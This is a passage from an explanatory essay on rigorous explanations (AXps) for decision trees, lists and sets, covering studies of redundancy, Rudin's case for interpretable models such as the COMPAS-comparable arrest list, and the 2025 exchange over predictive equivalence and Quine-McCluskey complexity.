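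These figures are for the datasets with the highest averages, and the paper gives no mean over all datasets, so they don't show that a typical explanation from an IAI tree is 60 percent redundant. Many datasets had some instances with no redundancy, while other instances reached 80 to 100 percent. A value of 100 percent means that the model predicts the same class for every input, so the explanation needs no features. The figures would have been higher if the program had looked for the smallest AXp rather than any AXp.

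Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, give some idea of more typical values. They counted a literal as redundant if deleting it from a path would add only inputs that the tree's other paths already assign to the same class. Of 177 classification trees from IAI, 135 had at least one redundant literal, and in those trees about 10 percent of literals were redundant on average. The average was 33 percent for trees from scikit-learn, a widely used library that does not try to find optimal trees. The two studies used different datasets, and the later one counted literals in the model while the earlier one averaged over instances, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. They still suggest that redundancy is common but often well below 60 percent, and that better trees have less of it.

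Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, whose longest paths have 19 tests. On one of these paths, they found at least 10 of the tests redundant. They worked by hand because they could not get the tree in a machine-readable form. A doctor would surely prefer nine conditions to 19, but the example also shows that specialists can shorten a long path a good deal by inspection, even if they can't be sure that nothing more could be removed.

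### Short lists, long lists and the worst case

The experiment left out the lists that advocates of interpretable models would be most likely to choose. In the 2021 paper, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva excluded newer methods that learn sparse lists, because these methods handle only binary data and the resulting lists, with "a couple of rules", would not be of interest for their work. That was reasonable for a test of a solver's speed. But the 2023 paper reused the same data to draw a conclusion about whether people can understand decision lists, and the shortest lists matter most for that question.

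The figure for lists may also be too high for another reason. The procedure adds a feature only for earlier rules that predict another class. The description of the experiment instead adds one for every earlier rule. The difference can be large, as this list for "x1 or x2 or x3 or x4" shows:

1. If x1 = 1, predict 1.
2. Else if x2 = 1, predict 1.
3. Else if x3 = 1, predict 1.
4. Else if x4 = 1, predict 1.
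5. Else predict 0.

For the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the procedure gives {4}, which is an AXp because the earlier rules also predict 1. The version in the experiment's description gives {1, 2, 3, 4}, with 75 percent redundancy. If the program worked as described, some of the measured redundancy comes from features that a reader following the procedure would not include.

The hardness results don't fill this gap, because they concern the worst case as lists grow. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude from their NP-completeness proof that interpretability is "unattainable" for "why not?" questions about lists. But every rule that predicts 0 in the six-feature list above requires x6 = 1, so a reader can see at once that setting x6 to 0 changes the prediction to 1.

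They also conjecture that for any fixed way of finding explanations by hand, someone could construct a list on which it returns superfluous features. Taken literally, this is false. A patient person could free the features one at a time and check every combination of values, as the solver's search does, and would always end with an AXp, though on a long list this could take longer than a lifetime. The conjecture makes more sense for methods that take polynomial time. It then follows from the 2021 theorem if P ≠ NP, because a method that always returned a sufficient set without redundancy would find AXps in polynomial time, which the theorem rules out. We can't learn from either the theorem or the conjecture how long a list must be before a careful reader fails.

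### Decision sets and overlapping rules

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say less about decision sets, mainly because a set may not give every input a definite class. In 2025, Siala and colleagues, without Ignatiev, asked when a person can read an explanation off a decision set. They left out decision lists because of the difficulties the 2023 paper described.

The main obstacle is negative overlap, which occurs when two rules that predict different classes can fire on the same input. The model then needs some way to break the tie, so a reader can't rely on the condition of one rule to settle the prediction. Three rules from an example by Siala and colleagues show this and two kinds of redundancy:

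- If salary is above 0, size is not 140, age is above 10, colour is blue and weight is above 80, predict 1.
- If salary is above 0 and size is 140, predict 1.
- If size is above 120 and weight is below 85, predict 0.

The first and third rules overlap, for instance at size 130 and weight 82. In the first rule, "age above 10" is redundant because the example assumes that only people aged 18 or over have a salary. "Size is not 140" is redundant because the second rule already predicts 1 for the inputs that this condition excludes.

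Their algorithm finds overlaps by using a SAT solver to check, for each pair of rules with different predictions, whether both conditions can hold at once, given known facts such as the link between age and salary. Similar checks find redundant rules and literals. Siala and colleagues also state a result for rules whose literals all have the form "feature equals value". If a set of such rules has no negative overlap and the rule that fired has no redundant literal, the features in that rule are an AXp, so a person can read the explanation off the rule.

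The result needs one more condition. It holds if the default rule never fires or predicts a different class from the rule in question. Suppose instead that a set has the rules "if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, predict 1" and "if x1 = 0, predict 0", and predicts 1 by default. The rules don't overlap, and neither literal in the first rule is redundant by the paper's definition, because removing either would make the rule cover inputs that no rule for class 1 covered before. But x1 = 1 alone guarantees class 1, since the default rule predicts 1 when x2 = 0.

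Learned decision sets rarely meet these conditions. Siala and colleagues tested sets from two toolkits, leaving out those that took more than an hour to analyze. About 50 percent of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped in sets from Orange, a general data-mining toolkit, and 99 percent did in sets from Boomer. Boomer deliberately combines many overlapping rules to make its predictions more accurate, so a single rule from such a model explains very little. Both toolkits produced few redundant literals, so overlap was the main obstacle to reading explanations off these sets.

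## Do these results count against using interpretable models?

Getting short explanations by reading the model is only one of several reasons people recommend interpretable models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a prominent advocate of these models, mainly wants to keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical treatment. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

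### Rudin's case

The usual way to explain a black box is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected that the imitation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original. If the two models agree 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong 10 percent of the time, and users can't tell when. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

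Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin answered that COMPAS might use only features such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and she thinks many judges may not know this. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

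According to Rudin, a short decision list that a program called CORELS learned from data is as accurate as COMPAS:

1. If the age is 18 to 20 and the sex is male, predict arrest.
2. Else if the age is 21 to 23 and there are 2 or 3 prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Else if there are more than 3 prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Else predict no arrest.

This is the kind of sparse list that the 2023 experiment left out, and the manual procedure works well on it. It returns an AXp for everyone except women aged 18 to 20 with at most one prior offence. For a 19-year-old woman with no prior offences, it uses her sex to block rule 1, her age to block rule 2 and her record to block rule 3. Her age is redundant because her record also blocks rule 2, so the AXp is {sex, prior offences}. One extra feature in a few cases is a small defect. A reader can also quickly see from the list that the model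 treats young men and young women differently, which a court might well want to discuss.

Rudin's argument depends on simple models being accurate enough. She wrote in 2018 that complex models often have no significant advantage on structured data with meaningful features. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gave a theoretical reason. When outcomes are noisy, complex models generalise poorly, so modellers move to simpler classes, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well. When many models are equally good, which is called the Rashomon effect, some of them are likely to be simple. The argument applies only when outcomes are noisy and simple models can approximate the complex ones. Rudin does not extend it to images and language, where neural networks dominate.

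Simple models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The black box had an AUC of 0.917 and the interpretable model 0.900, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A predictor built from SHAP's explanations of the black box reached 0.895. The study concluded that an accurate black box with explanations loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown. But explanations that score well on average can still be wrong in particular cases, which was Rudin's concern.

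*Epistemic Compression* (2026) still recommends inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, partly because simple models need little new data when conditions change. It predicts that black-box foundation models will often fail to beat established clinical risk scores by a meaningful margin in trials by 2029. This forecast still needs to be tested and is not evidence for the recommendation.

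### What rigorous explanations change

AXps weaken one part of Rudin's argument. In the arrest list, "five prior offences" is an AXp for a 19-year-old man with that record, because the list predicts arrest for anyone with five prior offences. This explanation is completely faithful, but it doesn't cover people with fewer offences, so it could not replace the model. An explanation of a black box can therefore be exact without making the black box unnecessary. However, computing an AXp requires a full description of the model, which the owner of a secret program may refuse to provide. So AXps weaken Rudin's objection to complicated models where a solver can explain them, but don't affect her objection to proprietary ones.

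In their 2023 paper, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that people can have several good reasons for choosing an interpretable model when the stakes are high. The one they name is that software can explain these models quickly. In their experiment, checking an explanation for redundancy took a small fraction of a second per instance. They deny only that people can find correct and irreducible explanations by inspection. A hospital could accept this and still choose a decision list, as long as it also ran an explainer.

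### The exchange over decision trees

Rudin and Margo Seltzer, who had both worked on the method behind the tic-tac-toe tree in the previous section, later helped develop a remedy for redundancy. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) accepted that tree paths often contain redundant variables, but they were mainly interested in the related problem that different trees can make exactly the same predictions. For example, a tree for "x1 and x2" can test either feature first. If x1 is missing and x2 is 0, the tree that starts with x1 can't make a prediction, although the answer is 0 whatever x1 is.

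They solve this by rewriting the tree as a formula in which the tests have no order. They join all the paths to class 1 with "or" and simplify the result with the Quine-McCluskey method, a procedure from the 1950s that finds a shortest equivalent "or of ands". They do the same for class 0. No term in the final formulas contains a redundant variable, so every term that an instance satisfies is an AXp.

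The tic-tac-toe tree shows how much this can help. Simplified by hand, it predicts class 1 if at least one of these conditions holds:

- x1 = 1
- x2 = 1 and x4 = 1
- x2 = 1 and x5 = 1
- x3 = 1 and x4 = 1
- x3 = 1 and x5 = 1

The instance (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) satisfies only the last condition, which gives the AXp {3, 5}, while its path through the tree has five tests. The instance (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) satisfies the last four conditions, which are its four AXps, including the two that specialists missed when they inspected the tree. Once software has rewritten the tree as this formula, a reader can therefore find AXps by inspection, as the 2023 definition of "comprehensible" requires.

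McTavish and colleagues call the new form "globally interpretable" because a simple formula describes the whole tree. But a shortest formula can leave out some AXps. For example, the two-term formula "x1 and x2, or not x1 and x3" omits the condition x2 = x3 = 1, which also guarantees class 1. To list every AXp, they use a longer formula, the Blake canonical form, which contains all the irreducible sufficient conditions.

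Duplicate trees turned out to be common. For data on repeat arrests, a search for all nearly optimal trees of depth 3 or less returned 12,785 trees on average, but these represented only 2,135 different classifiers. The new form also works better with missing data. On four datasets, when each feature had a 50 percent chance of being missing, it could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the tree's paths could.

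Marques-Silva and Ignatiev replied in September 2025 with *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*. They agreed that removing duplicate trees is important but criticised the method on two grounds.

Their main criticism is that the Quine-McCluskey method can take exponential time, because it first generates all irreducible sufficient conditions, and even a small tree can have a huge number of them. They constructed trees with r pairs of features and one extra feature. For one instance, the prediction changes if the extra feature changes or if both features in any pair change. An AXp must therefore contain the extra feature and one feature from each pair, which gives 2ʳ AXps. A tree with three pairs has 8, and a tree with 200 pairs has more than 10⁶⁰ despite having only 1,203 nodes.

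The other criticism concerns correctness. A function can have several shortest formulas, so a program that picks one unpredictably could return different formulas for two equivalent trees and wrongly report that the trees differ. McTavish and colleagues avoid this by sorting the input and requiring a deterministic program, and their proof is valid under those conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev answer that nobody has formally proved that SymPy, the software library in question, is deterministic. The error is possible but has not been observed, and McTavish's group told them that it had examined SymPy's code and tested its results.

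Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also gave a simpler way to check whether two trees are equivalent. It takes each pair of paths, one from each tree, that lead to different classes, and checks whether any input could follow both. The trees are equivalent if and only if no such input exists. This takes polynomial time, and similar checks find an AXp or decide whether a prediction is certain when values are missing.

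Their own algorithms were much faster than SymPy on the trees they built to trigger the worst case. SymPy took 2,789 seconds to simplify a tree with 39 nodes, and they stopped it after 150,000 seconds, or almost 42 hours, on one with 45. On a tree with 1,203 nodes, their algorithms found an AXp in 1.71 seconds and checked equivalence in 3.7 seconds. With 6,003 nodes, these tasks took about 225 and 469 seconds.

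Those trees are artificial, and McTavish and colleagues had said that their method is efficient for trees with few leaves. But in their own tests on trees deeper than three levels, the simplification did not finish within 12 hours on two datasets, so they skipped it for the larger formulas. They also added an algorithm for missing data that takes time proportional to the number of leaves. For explaining single predictions and comparing trees, the polynomial-time algorithms are clearly better.

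AXps and equivalence checks do not replace the short formula, however. An AXp explains one prediction, and an equivalence check returns only "yes" or "no", while the formula lets a person see everything the tree does. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that shortening the formula can matter for interpretability. They also note that a tree never needs an "or of ands" larger than the tree itself. So the formula may be short even when it is very hard to find.

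Some of their results apply beyond trees. For naive Bayes, nearest-neighbour and monotonic classifiers, among others, finding an AXp and making a prediction with missing data can both be done in polynomial time. They also proved that two classifiers make the same prediction on every input exactly when they have the same AXps for every class. Decision lists remain difficult because, by the translation from SAT described earlier, a fast method for checking whether any given list is equivalent to the rule "always predict minus" would also solve SAT quickly.

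### The claim that the proposals are "discredited"

In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva said that proposals to use interpretable models instead of complex ones had been "largely discredited". He cited four papers, three of which he co-wrote with Ignatiev, including the 2023 paper. The fourth is the one by McTavish, Rudin and their colleagues.

That fourth paper says that decision trees "can be misleading", because a tree suggests an order of tests that the classifier itself does not require. It also accepts the results on redundancy. But it treats both as repairable faults, and it cites research showing that simple trees compete well with complicated ones when outcomes are noisy. The 2023 paper says there are valid reasons to use interpretable models. These papers discredit the idea that a path through a tree is always a concise explanation, but not Rudin's proposal, which rests on accuracy,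 openness and the ability to find mistakes.

### Understanding a model and explaining a prediction

The two sides also want different things from a model. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev assume that its internal details are generally "of no interest" to the person making a decision, who wants to know why the model made a particular prediction. That may be true of a loan officer with a single application, but it is less true of someone who has to approve the model or find its faults. Rudin describes working on a model of manhole fires and explosions in New York, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could understand the simpler model, and their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem. An AXp for one manhole would have been less useful for this.

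The best reply is that reading the whole model becomes impractical as the model grows. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev mention a published tree for diagnosing heart disease that has 161 nodes. Few people could keep such a tree in mind, while an AXp might still be short. This supports using software to explain large trees, but it doesn't justify replacing a three-rule list with something more complicated.

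Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's claims about readers are also less well supported than their theorems. In the 2023 paper, they repeatedly refer to what the "average human decision maker" could work out, but they had no participants and measured redundancy rather than whether people understand an explanation. A shorter explanation may not be more convincing. A doctor might distrust a diagnosis that leaves out a symptom she considers important, even if that symptom is logically redundant. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev can reply that redundant conditions mislead people about what the prediction depends on. Both effects are plausible, and only experiments with readers can show which one matters more.

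### Impossible inputs and long explanations

As the first section explained, an AXp can contain redundant features because it also covers impossible inputs. The formulas of McTavish and colleagues can contain redundant conditions for the same reason. Their method turns a numerical feature into several yes-or-no features, such as "age under 5" and "age under 8". Suppose a tree predicts class 1 only if both are true. The first implies the second, but the simplification keeps both because it also covers the impossible case of someone who is under 5 but not under 8.

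The 2025 algorithms of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev avoid this problem by combining all conditions on the same original feature before checking whether an input can meet them. Links between different features, such as age and salary, still require separate background knowledge. The 2023 paper cites work by Jinqiang Yu, Ignatiev and others that takes such constraints into account. The resulting explanations depend on the constraints being correct, since a false one could remove a feature that matters.

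Even without superfluous features, an explanation can be too long to grasp. Rudin recommends sparse models because people can handle only about seven items at once, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite the same psychological research when they admit that an AXp may be too large. One answer is a probabilistic explanation, which has to preserve the prediction only with high probability, such as 95 percent. It usually needs fewer features, but it doesn't rule out exceptions.

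Probabilistic explanations are also harder to make irreducible. Suppose a model predicts 1 unless x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and all four inputs are equally likely. For the instance (1, 1), the chances of keeping the prediction are:

| Features held | Chance that the prediction stays 1 |
|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 100 percent |
| x1 only | 50 percent |
| x2 only | 100 percent |
| none | 75 percent |

With a threshold of 70 percent, a search that first tries to free x2 has to keep it fixed, because fixing only x1 gives a probability of 50 percent. The search then frees x1 and stops with {2}, although the empty set would also meet the threshold. Freeing more features can raise the probability again, so a single pass over the features can miss a smaller explanation, even though one pass is enough for an ordinary AXp. Marques-Silva identifies this as a challenge for probabilistic explanations.

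### Which models can a solver explain?

If solvers could explain every model, the need for explanations would be a weak reason to prefer a simple one. Marques-Silva reports that better encodings and MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as many soft clauses as possible, already make it possible to explain fairly complex ensembles. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees or rules, so a person can't follow it as they would a single list. Ignatiev co-wrote two papers on this in 2026, *Rigorous explanations for tree ensembles* and, with Hao Hu and Marques-Silva, *Efficient explanations for rule ensembles*.

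Neural networks are the main exception. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva published the first experiments on computing AXps for them in 2019, and Marques-Silva sees "no observable improvements since then" for AXps that hold across the whole feature space. Researchers have turned to weaker guarantees. A distance-restricted AXp holds only for inputs within a certain distance of the instance. Another approach computes AXps from a sample of the model's behaviour, such as its training data, without encoding the network. These AXps are guaranteed to hold for the sample but may fail for other inputs.

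For tabular data, it therefore makes sense to try a sparse list or tree first and to use a solver when someone needs an irreducible explanation. If a tree ensemble is clearly more accurate, being hard to read no longer rules it out, provided a solver can explain its predictions in time and the people responsible don't need to understand the whole model. Large neural networks currently offer neither a readable structure nor plain AXps, so an organisation that must guarantee an explanation for every prediction has a strong reason to choose another model.
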